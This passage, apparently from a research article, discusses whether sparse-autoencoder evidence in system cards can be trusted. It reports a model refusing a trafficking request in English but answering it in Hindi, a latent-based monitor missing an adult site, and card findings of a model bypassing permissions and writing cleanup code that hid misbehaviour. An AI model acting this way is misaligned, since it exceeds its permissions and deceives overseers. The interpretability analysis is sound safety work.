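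Weng and colleagues used the database to study a request to sell a child for sex. The model refused in English but gave a harmful answer in Hindi. Latents described as relating to human trafficking and sexual exploitation were much less active for the Hindi version, and the activity of one fell from 0.62 to zero. Weng and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't understand the concepts well enough in Hindi. This is a useful lead, but it comes from one request, and the lower activity may not have caused the harmful answer. A stronger test would raise the activity of those latents on the Hindi request and check whether the model then refused.

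In another of their examples, a monitor that relied only on three well-described latents would have missed onlyfans.com. These latents were active for many of the 20 pornographic websites they tested but almost inactive for onlyfans.com, even though the model consistently classified it as adult content.

### Evidence from inside models in system cards

Developers already use such evidence in system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Karvonen and colleagues mention Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use internal tools to investigate questions with no known answer. These include whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested, whether it is thinking about how its work will be graded, and whether it has negative emotions that it doesn't express.

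The team's summary of the August study, written partly by Anthropic researchers, gives two typical conclusions from recent cards: that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", and that a model knew its cleanup code was hiding misbehaviour. Both concern what a particular model represented during a particular action. None of the team's examples from the cards is an explanation score or an average over neurons or latents.

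Such a finding can matter even if the tool is unreliable on average. An auditor may look closely at a case because the output was specific and surprising, and such an output may carry more information than a typical one in the August study. The co-author's comment adds that one of the main uses of these tools in Anthropic's cards is measuring how much harmful behaviour depends on a model's awareness of being tested. This is one of the hardest situations to test from outside.

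However, the conclusions often imply a causal claim. Readers told that a model regarded its bypass as legitimate may infer that it would not have done the same thing had it known that it lacked permission. The August study gives little reason to trust such inferences when they are based on tools that only read activations. The team recommends treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. It also notes that most case studies in the cards don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the internal evidence added.

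An average explanation score would not fill that gap. Suppose a card cites a latent described as "being tested". Its value as evidence depends on how much more often it is active when the model recognises a test than when it doesn't. If it is active 90% of the time when the model recognises a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't, it is strong evidence. If the second figure is 80%, it is almost no evidence. The mean score over the SAE's other 65,000 latents would be the same in both cases.
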